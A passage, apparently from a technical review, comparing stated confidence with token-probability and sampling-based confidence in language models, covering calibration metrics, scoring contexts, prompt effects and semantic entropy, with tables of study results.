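| TriviaQA: GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.097 / 0.076 | 0.142 / 0.138 | 0.869 / 0.879 |
| TriviaQA: GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.067 / 0.038 | 0.077 / 0.084 | 0.950 / 0.937 |
| TriviaQA: Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.079 / 0.059 | 0.117 / 0.160 | 0.915 / 0.839 |
| TriviaQA: Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.089 / 0.071 | 0.137 / 0.141 | 0.882 / 0.903 |
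| TriviaQA: Llama 2 | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.124 / 0.067 | 0.156 / 0.186 | 0.865 / 0.793 |
| SciQ: GPT-3.5 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.180 / 0.084 | 0.223 / 0.214 | 0.752 / 0.744 |
| SciQ: GPT-4 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.165 / 0.084 | 0.186 / 0.165 | 0.820 / 0.843 |
| SciQ: Claude 1 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.149 / 0.103 | 0.195 / 0.247 | 0.786 / 0.663 |
| SciQ: Claude 2 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.176 / 0.054 | 0.237 / 0.201 | 0.762 / 0.776 |
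| SciQ: Llama 2 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.189 / 0.053 | 0.243 / 0.239 | 0.707 / 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA: GPT-3.5 | 0.451 / 0.389 | 0.317 / 0.256 | 0.345 / 0.322 | 0.418 / 0.545 |
| TruthfulQA: GPT-4 | 0.445 / 0.350 | 0.334 / 0.156 | 0.362 / 0.227 | 0.462 / 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA: Claude 1 | 0.432 / 0.440 | 0.304 / 0.134 | 0.335 / 0.204 | 0.418 / 0.411 |
| TruthfulQA: Claude 2 | 0.409 / 0.345 | 0.368 / 0.115 | 0.405 / 0.215 | 0.319 / 0.573 |
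| TruthfulQA: Llama 2 | 0.405 / 0.386 | 0.361 / 0.172 | 0.396 / 0.266 | 0.407 / 0.502 |

The AUC in the last column is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC. It is roughly 1 minus AURC, and higher is better. A random ranking gets an area equal to the model's accuracy, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5.

GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA illustrates the main result. With stated confidence, its ECE falls by about half, from 0.140 to 0.068, but its rescaled Brier score and AUC hardly change. Stated confidence is better scaled here but contains about as much information. On SciQ, the same model's ECE falls only from 0.256 to 0.234.

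Across all 15 rows, stated confidence has the lower ECE in 12, the lower rescaled Brier score in 10 and the higher AUC in 8, which is about what chance would give. On TriviaQA, the sampled share has a clearly higher AUC for Claude 1 (0.915 against 0.839) and Llama 2 (0.865 against 0.793).

Stated confidence does best on TruthfulQA, where it has a lower rescaled Brier score for all five models. This makes sense because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. When choosing from a list of phrases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also expressed less confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, so their stated confidence varied with the kind of question.

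One reason to be careful with the other columns is that the two methods can differ in accuracy, which affects both the Brier score and the AUC. The sampling method uses the most common of ten answers, while the stated-confidence method gives a single answer.

Second, the rescaled columns may make the models' probabilities look worse than they are. A constant confidence of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25, and a high temperature pulls confidence towards 0.5, so rescaling should be able to bring scores down to about 0.25. Yet on TruthfulQA the sampled shares still score between 0.335 and 0.405 after rescaling. This is probably because ten matching samples out of ten give a confidence of exactly 1, which no temperature can lower, whereas it could have lowered a token probability of 0.95 or 0.999.

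### Which tokens to score

Researchers with access to token probabilities must decide which tokens to count. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried three options on GPT-3, which returned these probabilities: the product of the token probabilities over the whole response, the same product corrected for length, and the probability of only the answer's tokens, such as "35". The questions came from five datasets covering business ethics, law, school mathematics, dates and general knowledge. The stated confidence came from the same responses, so both measures applied to the same answers.

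When the prompt asked GPT-3 to reason before answering, the product of token probabilities over the whole response was close to zero for nearly every answer. With confidence that low, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about equal to the accuracy. On four of the five datasets, this measure's ECE matched the model's accuracy almost exactly, for example 0.5230 against 0.5231 on the mathematics questions.

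With a different prompt, which asked GPT-3 for several guesses, the product of token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.077 on mathematics questions, against 0.774 for stated confidence. The product's error was small mainly because its values were low and GPT-3 got only 11.5% of the questions right.

Averaged over the five datasets, the probability of the answer's own tokens gave GPT-3 an AUROC of 0.625 with the several-guesses prompt and 0.554 with the reasoning prompt. Stated confidence reached 0.542 and 0.503. Xiong and colleagues conclude, correctly, that token-based methods are better but the gap is narrow (0.605 against 0.522 for stated confidence). However, 0.522 is barely above the chance level of 0.5, so stated confidence was almost useless for spotting GPT-3's errors.

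Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the length-corrected probability of the whole response, explanation included. Every channel scored the same response, but the researchers had to drop an average of 17% of responses because their software could not extract an answer or a confidence. These four models from the full results cover every possible combination of winners:

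| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| Grok-3 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.733 | 0.791 |

All five OpenAI models with token probabilities follow the GPT-4.1 pattern, in which token probability has the better ECE and stated confidence has the better AUROC.

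I would not read much into GPT-4.1's low token ECE, however.

If a score is too high at every confidence level, its average equals the accuracy plus the ECE. That gives an average of about 0.89 for Gemma 2B, which was right 15% of the time, and 0.94 for Qwen3-1.7B, which was right 40% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the average can be at most 0.87. The average score barely changes while accuracy goes from 15% to 79%, which suggests that the score mostly measures how predictable the wording of an explanation is. GPT-4.1's accuracy happens to be close to the score's usual average.

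*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that, on about 2,500 medical exam questions from a US dataset, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, while the probability of its response token had an AUROC of 0.87. In the MMLU-Pro study, GPT-4o's stated confidence had almost the same AUROC (0.706), but its token score reached only 0.646. A plausible cause of the lower token score is that tokens from the explanation diluted it, though the questions also differ and may account for some of the gap.

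Short answers avoid this dilution. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.700. A score computed from the first answer token alone averaged 0.875 on PopQA.

### A fitted threshold against an unfitted word

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, also favour token probability, but their main result depends heavily on fitting a threshold. They gave four models Google search queries from the Natural Questions dataset and asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". For token probability, they averaged the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and called an answer certain if the average fell below the threshold.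 They chose the threshold that worked best on a labelled 20% of the questions.

Their metric, alignment, is the share of answers that are either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. The table adds a baseline calculated from the accuracy figures, which is the alignment that would result from calling every answer uncertain.

| Model | Always "uncertain" | Stated | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
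| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.598 | 0.518 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.577 | 0.525 | 0.674 |

Token probability beats stated confidence by 9 to 27 points but beats the baseline by only 2 to 10. Much of its lead over stated confidence comes from the threshold, which could adapt to these models usually being wrong on these questions, an adjustment that stated confidence lacked. Stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since 47% of the answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled certain were right, compared with 26% of those it labeled uncertain.

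Ni and colleagues also report rank correlations between confidence and correctness, which need no threshold. Token probability had the higher Spearman correlation in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.35 for token probability and 0.19 for stated confidence. For Mistral, stated confidence had the higher correlation, at 0.28 compared with 0.23. These results are better evidence for token probability than the alignment figures, although stated confidence is at a disadvantage in any ranking because it had only two values.

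Compared with the baseline, token probability was more useful on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones, which changes another of the study's conclusions. The researchers asked the two GPT-3.5 models to name celebrities' parents, which they often could, and to name a child of a given parent, which they rarely could. Alignment was higher on the child questions, and the researchers conclude that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better there. But calling every answer uncertain already achieves 0.846 and 0.868 on those questions, and token probability adds only about a point. On the parent questions, token probability beats the better constant by 14 and 19 points.

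*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence in four models and 0.03–0.11 for token probability. Only the token probabilities had been temperature-scaled, so the comparison can't show which measure was better calibrated before scaling.

### Before and after tuning

If tuning is what gives stated confidence its advantage, the advantage should be absent in base models. The MMLU-Pro study allows a test, because it includes six Qwen3 models in both base and tuned versions. These are their ECE values:

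| Qwen3 model | Stated, base | Stated, tuned | Token, base | Token, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.711 | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.579 |
| 1.7B | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.435 | 0.539 |
| 4B | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| 8B | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.310 | 0.363 |
| 14B | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.292 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.324 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.269 |

Token probability has a lower ECE than stated confidence in all six base models, but a higher one in five of the six tuned models. In every case, tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence and worsened that of token probability. Tao and colleagues describe tuning as an improvement for every channel, which contradicts their own ECE figures for token probability.

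However, the token score ranked answers better after tuning in five of the six models, as measured by AUROC, which rose from 0.595 to 0.700 at 14B. This fits the idea that tuning distorts the scale of the probabilities without removing their information.

The pattern supports the 2023 claim better than the original experiment did, because it uses token probabilities and compares models before and after tuning. However, it comes from only one model family, and the token score includes the explanation. The tuned 32B model, which has no base version in the study, is an exception, with a lower ECE for token probability (0.149) than for stated confidence (0.228).

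### Questions in African languages

Grimbly compared token probability and stated confidence in English and 16 African languages, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One prompt asked for an answer letter, and the token score was that letter's share of the probability across all the options. A separate prompt, modelled on the 2023 prompt, asked for an answer and a percentage.

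On the exam questions in AfriMMLU, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in the African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability, counting only questions where both prompts gave a readable answer. Stated confidence had the higher ECE in six of the seven models. In English, the two measures had almost the same ECE, so stated confidence did not have the advantage it had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, stated confidence was only slightly worse than token probability in the African languages.

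Stated confidence also ranked answers less well than token probability did. On a somewhat smaller set of questions, its AUROC was 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 and 0.60 for token probability.

The large calibration errors in the African languages come mostly from the scale of the confidence scores. The models got only about a third of the questions right, and their confidence did not fall to match. Platt scaling, fitted for each language, lowered the ECE to about 0.05 for token probability and 0.04 for stated confidence. After this correction, stated confidence looks as well calibrated as token probability, but its ranking of African-language answers is still close to chance, so it is little help in deciding which of those answers to check.

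### Newer models

These comparisons are becoming harder to run on the leading commercial models, as more of them withhold token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), no Claude model has ever returned them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 sometimes do, but for at most five candidate tokens at each position, where GPT-4.1 gave twenty, and five is too few to cover every letter on a question with ten options.

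Recent tests of leading models often measure only stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. *ConfidenceBench* leaves the comparison with token probabilities for future work.

Token probabilities are also harder to use with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. By the end of the chain, the answer is often settled and its token probability is close to 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gets around this for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model by cutting the chain at 95% of its length, forcing a one-token answer and reading the probabilities there. The resulting probabilities are usable, but they describe the model just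 before it finishes reasoning.

Even when token probabilities are available, they are better calibrated than stated confidence in some studies and worse in others. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tested models on questions about images. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an ECE below 0.20, while its token probability had an ECE of 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.49 on another. This is a much larger advantage for stated confidence than most text-only studies have found.

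The 2023 comparison needed only the model's text output, so researchers can repeat it on any model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) repeated it for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Sampling agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the lower (better) AURC (0.30 against 0.44). With so few questions, both results are too uncertain to establish which measure is better.

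### Prompt, answer and channel change together

A benchmark comparison can show which of two complete procedures did better for a given model and type of question, which is often all a developer needs. It can't easily show why, because the procedures may differ in the prompt, the answer and the method of reading confidence.

When stated confidence and token probability are measured with separate prompts, the model may give different answers. In the African-language study, the two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the AfriMMLU questions. Accuracy can then differ between the prompts, which changes ECE even if confidence stays the same. In an extreme example from Xiong and colleagues, which used only stated confidence, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so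 the lower ECE did not come from better separation of right and wrong answers.

Taking both scores from a single response removes this problem but creates another, because the prompt then also asks for a confidence and perhaps an explanation. A developer who wanted only token probabilities would probably use a shorter prompt, which might produce different probabilities. This design compares the two scores on the same answers, but it may not test token probability as people would use it.

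Grimbly partly checked this by looking only at questions where both prompts produced the same answer. Stated confidence was still worse calibrated in the African languages, so different answers can't fully explain the result. The prompts still differed, however, and Grimbly suggests fixing the answer first and then asking for a confidence. Kim and Kang found that even for the same answer, which measure does better can depend on how the answer's token probability is read.

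## Experiments that keep the answer fixed and change how its probability is read

A token probability is always conditional on the text before it. "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.05 after a bare question and 0.9 after a prompt that demands a one-word reply, although the second prompt adds no information about Australia. Benchmark comparisons rarely vary this earlier text, called the scoring context, but a few experiments do. The most thorough, by Kim and Kang, holds the answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and changes only how the researchers obtain the token probability.

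### From a prompt to a number

To score an answer, the software first assembles the scoring context. For a chat model, this includes the chat template's markers, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the user's question and the marker that opens the model's reply. It may also include the first words of the reply, such as "Answer:". The software then adds the answer's tokens and runs the model once over the whole text to get the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The software can place any string after any text, so the answer may be one that the model wrote in a different context or never wrote at all.

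The token probabilities then have to become a single number. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Method | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Length-normalized likelihood (geometric mean) | (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.73 |
| First token | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Weakest token | 0.5 | 0.50 |

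The product is the model's probability of starting its reply with exactly this answer. The geometric mean, 0.71, corrects for length but is not the probability of any event, so there is no general reason to expect it to match accuracy.

The two means are close here, but the geometric mean is more sensitive to an improbable token. If the third probability were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the geometric mean would fall to 0.19 and the arithmetic mean only to 0.57. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that the geometric mean often works better on mathematical answers, and suggests that an occasional improbable step is a useful sign of error. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of generated code, includes a score that uses only the least probable token. But in a test on three benchmarks in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), scoring by the least probable token made ordinary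 language models so underconfident that their ECE reached 0.567.

Multiple-choice questions allow another method, a softmax restricted to the option letters:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, the other three letters share 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 goes to words such as "The" and "Sure". The raw probability of A is 0.30, but its probability restricted to the four letters is 0.75. Researchers publish results for both under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated both for five small tuned models on five benchmarks, with five prompts each. The choice changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with restricted ones. Part of the average change arose because the researchers'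 software used one rule to find the model's chosen letter and another to grade it. With a single rule, the average change was 0.114.

Most vocabularies contain "D" and "D" with a space in front as separate tokens, each with its own probability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU with 15 models. Using the version with the space lowered the ECE of the base model Gemma 3 4B from 0.074 to 0.017, and it changed which model had the highest accuracy. In the four models labelled as instruction-tuned, ECE changed by less than 0.01 in either direction.

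### Answers that can be written in several ways

Asked who the first US president was, a model might give "George Washington" a probability of 0.60, "Washington" 0.25, "John Adams" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Its total probability for the right man is 0.85, but the token probability of "George Washington" is only 0.60. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect after the "surface forms", or spellings, that compete for the same probability. The effect can also change which answer the model chooses. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" a higher probability than the rarer spelling "U.S. of A."

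*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by subtracting the probability of each option's listed spelling from the total probability of all its spellings, then adding up the differences. The paper also shows that the effect can't change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With the options "George Washington" and "John Adams", the outside probability is 0.30 and the gap is 0.50, so the effect can't change the choice, but the confidence is still 25 points too low.

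Holtzman and colleagues correct for rare spellings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on a set of science questions from 33% to 58%, though it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 58% to 54%. The resulting ratio helps with choosing among options, but it can exceed 1, so it can't serve directly as a confidence.

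The prompt also affects how probability is divided among different ways of writing the same answer. After a bare question, a chat model may put most of its probability on a full sentence, leaving little for a short answer. An instruction to be brief shifts probability to the short answer, raising its token probability even if the model's total probability for the right man stays at 0.85.

### Replies that do not begin with the answer

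First-token probability has a further problem in chat models, which may start a reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply. They tested six tuned models on MMLU with a prompt that asked for a single letter. The two choices differed on 51% of the questions for Llama 2 7B Chat and 9% for Mixtral 8x7B. The Llama model's accuracy was 35% by first token and 41% by written reply.

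The prompt could also affect the first token differently from the written reply. When the prompt for opinion questions included a formatting example whose answer happened to be "C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers remained much more evenly spread.

Some of the mismatch between the first token and the written answer arises because the model puts other tokens before its answer letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 models open with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually repeats "Answer:" before its letter. Reading the second or third token instead made the choices slightly more stable when the researchers added typos or reordered the options, but the written answers were still more stable. When the first token and the written answer disagree, the first-token probability measures confidence in a different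 answer from the one the model wrote.

A later remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token was an option letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. The model's calibration error, measured with adaptive bins, fell from 0.206 to 0.129. With this opening, an "A" is also less likely to be the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C" rather than the model's answer.

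The remedy works unevenly, and for Phi-4 it raised the share of valid letters only from 11% to 41%. It also changes what is measured, because the probability now describes what the model would answer if it had to answer immediately. Cappelletti and colleagues show that accuracy with the added opening is similar to the accuracy of free replies, but the model could still be picking different letters.

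### The effect of the chat template

The chat template is part of the scoring context too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated much of its effect by scoring all four option letters on every question, with and without the template, so the scored answers and their grades stayed the same and only the probabilities changed. Adding the template raised the ECE of all six tuned models, by between 0.002 (Qwen3 4B) and 0.049 (Llama 3.1 8B). But the instruction also changed slightly, from a description of the question to a command to answer it, so the template may not account for the whole increase.

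A template can also add text that the user never sees. The Qwen2.5 template adds a sentence that gives the model's name and maker unless the user supplies another system prompt, and the Ministral 3 template adds a long default system prompt. Two researchers who type the same question can therefore score the answer in different contexts.

### Kim and Kang's experiment

Kim and Kang tested five tuned open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model answered about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and a set of four MMLU subjects. All answers were in free text, even for questions that were originally multiple-choice. This gave 20 settings, one for each pairing of model and dataset.

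Each model first received Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and its probability. The researchers recorded the guess, the stated probability and the grade, and kept all three fixed. They then measured the guess's token probability in several contexts. In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the reply begins with the guess. In the original context, the user's message is the prompt that produced the guess, and the reply begins with "Guess:" followed by the guess.

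The average token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. This was more than a change of scale, because the token score's AUROC also improved in all 20 settings, rising on average from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated confidences didn't change, so their AUROC stayed at 0.702. On average, then, token probability ranked the answers worse than stated confidence in the bare context and better in the original one.

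For each setting, Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the two channels and how far the change of context moved it:

| Metric | Average size of the gap in the bare context | Average shift of the gap | Settings in which the better channel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.304 | 0.287 | 8 |
| AUROC | 0.145 | 0.189 | 8 |

The last column counts only changes that the confidence intervals support. Without that requirement, the better channel changed in 8 settings for ECE and 13 for AUROC. The shift was distinguishable from zero in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC.

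For three models on SciQ, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability when the token probability came from the bare context, but a higher ECE when it came from the original context. The answers were the same in both cases, so a paper could have reported either measure as clearly better calibrated, depending on which context it used.

Recalibration doesn't remove the difference. Kim and Kang fitted a flexible increasing function to the token scores within each context, which corrects any consistent distortion of the scale. The Brier score was still 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the original one. Corrections also didn't transfer between contexts. When applied to bare scores, the correction from the original context gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than a correction fitted to the bare scores. A company that rewrites its prompt may therefore need to set its threshold again.

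### Which part of the prompt matters

The two contexts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang built up the longer prompt in steps. They scored the same guesses after four versions of the user's message, starting the reply with either "Answer:" or "Guess:".

| User's message | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
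| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short answer | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short answer changes AUROC the most in both columns. After that edit, the opening word hardly affects the ranking. When the reply starts with "Guess:", requesting a probability raises the scores but changes the AUROC by only 0.002. The size of each change depends on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't assign fixed shares of the shift to the parts of the prompt.

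The instruction to be brief most likely helps by reducing the probability that goes to competing spellings. After a question alone, the model's probability for a short guess partly depends on how likely it was to reply with a short guess at all, which has little to do with whether the guess is right. The instruction settles the form of the reply, so the remaining uncertainty is more about the content. The space before the first token also differs between the contexts, but it can't explain the improvement, because adding "Answer:" and a space to the reply after the question alone left the AUROC slightly lower than in the bare context.

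An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models ten differently worded prompts that all required a short answer. They calculated the standard deviation of each confidence score across answers with the same meaning, then subtracted the average from 1. Length-normalized likelihood scored 0.94 on SciQ and 0.95 on PopQA, so rewording the instruction changed it little. Two contexts as far apart as Kim and Kang's would score at most 0.71 on this scale.

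The headline shift in AUROC is therefore probably larger than the difference between two sensible set-ups. A developer who wants short answers will normally ask for them. With that instruction, the AUROC was already 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the full prompt. The bare context is more realistic when someone scores answers from another prompt or another model.

An answer's token probability also depends on whether it is read in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-answer instruction and no request for a probability. For these answers, token AUROC was highest in the prompt that had produced them (0.775), lower in the prompt asking for a guess and a probability (0.730), and much lower in the bare context (0.573). Greedy decoding explains part of why probabilities are higher in the original prompt, since it picks the tokens that are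 most probable in that context. Where the two prompts led to different answers, the original guess scored 0.318 higher than the alternative in its own context and 0.016 lower in the bare one. A probability threshold based on a model's own answers will tend to be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

### Other choices in the measurement

Kim and Kang measured how much other choices changed the gap between the channels. The grading row leaves out TruthfulQA, where exact matches are very rare.

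| Choice | ECE gap, bare context | ECE gap, original context | AUROC gap, bare context | AUROC gap, original context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the token probabilities differently | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Exact instead of lenient grading | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Another ECE estimator | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | – | – |

The effect of grading depends heavily on the context. Exact matching lowered accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. In the bare context, token probability was usually below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so lower accuracy made token probability look better calibrated and stated confidence look worse. In the original context, both were above accuracy, so both errors grew by about the same amount and the gap between them barely changed.

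Three contexts and two ways of combining the token probabilities make six possible protocols. The choice of protocol changed which channel was better in 9 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC, though these counts ignore statistical uncertainty.

Some software mistakenly scores the reference answer instead of the model's own, which can make token probability look better than it is. In the original context, this raised the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference answer had an average score of 0.46 when the model was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. Computing this score requires the reference answer, which is already enough to find the errors without a confidence score.

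### Multiple-choice questions and other models

The context mattered much less when the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison in this format on SciQ and MMLU. The ECE gap moved by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B it moved by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The better channel never changed under AUROC, and it changed in one of ten settings under ECE. This result also suggests that the instruction is the main cause, because the shorter prompt in this format already asked for only a letter. Multiple-choice comparisons are probably less exposed to this problem, although the Qwen result shows that it can still affect them.

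The ECE gap also shifted in larger models, by an average of between 0.306 and 0.359 in three Qwen2.5 models of up to 72B parameters and in Ministral 3 14B. Asking for a percentage from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal made little difference. In base models the average shift was only 0.140, and token AUROC rose in 9 of 20 settings. That comparison is weak because three of the five base models followed the format on fewer than 40% of the questions.

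Because the answers and grades stay fixed, differences between contexts can't come from changes in accuracy, as they could if separate prompts were compared. But the experiment doesn't compare two complete systems, because a system built around the bare question would have produced different answers. It is also limited to short English answers, greedy decoding and grading by string matching. It includes no closed models, and the models don't reason before answering. Any such reasoning would become part of the scoring context.

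### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

The wording of an answer can also affect stated confidence. Kim and Kang started the model's reply with an answer of their choice and let the model fill in the probability. On TriviaQA, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative correct form listed in the dataset. The standard form was also much closer to the way the models wrote their own correct answers.

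This effect was larger than the effect of the answer being correct. Across all four datasets, a correct answer in its standard form got on average 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The wrong answer got more confidence in 22% of these pairs, and the two got the same in 46%. On TriviaQA, when the correct answer was in its alternative form, the wrong answer got slightly more confidence on average.

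The models' average confidence was 0.183 when the supplied answer was absurd because it belonged to a different question, compared with 0.761 when it was wrong but plausible. These averages come from different sets of questions, but the difference is large. A model's stated confidence may therefore help detect an answer of the wrong kind but be little help in checking a plausible answer from another source.

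### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for anyone comparing stated confidence with token probability. A report should give:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer;
- confirmation that the token score and the grade both belong to the model's own answer;
- the full scoring context, including the chat template and the point where the answer starts;
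- the rule for combining token probabilities;
- the grading rule and the answer format;
- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE;
- the ECE estimator and its bins;
- paired confidence intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where they exclude zero;
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer.

They also checked twelve published comparisons, which used 15 methods to measure probability. The papers fully described the scoring context for eleven methods. Six of these used a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and five, including those of Ni and colleagues and Tao and colleagues, used one that does. Nine methods had to combine several token probabilities, and the papers gave the rule for seven of them. Tian and colleagues' sampling method has no token score, so a researcher who repeats their comparison with an open model has to choose a scoring context that the original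 study never specified.

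## Studies that sample many answers and measure agreement

Sampling counts the answers a model writes instead of reading their token probabilities, so it needs no scoring context. The measured agreement still depends on the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing.

### From ten samples to a number

Sampling agreement and semantic entropy both start from repeated answers grouped by meaning. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and answers 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. Agreement is the share of the largest group, 0.6. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

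SE = −Σ p_g × ln(p_g), with the sum over all groups g.

Here p_g is a group's share of the answers, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Higher entropy means lower confidence. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30.

| Split of ten answers | Sampling agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
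| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

The two measures can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split, and so counts as more certain, even though its most common answer makes up only 50% of the samples rather than 60%.

Agreement also gives each answer its own confidence, so 1930 gets 0.3, whereas entropy describes the whole question and stays at 0.90 whichever answer the user sees. Entropy also isn't a probability. Dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a plausible 0.61 for the 6–3–1 split, but it gives 0.70 for the even split, and two conflicting answers can't both have a 70% chance of being right. Semantic entropy can therefore rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports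 an AUROC of 0.769 and an ECE of 0.453 for a small Llama model on one benchmark. On another, the AUROC was only 0.540.

### Where semantic entropy came from

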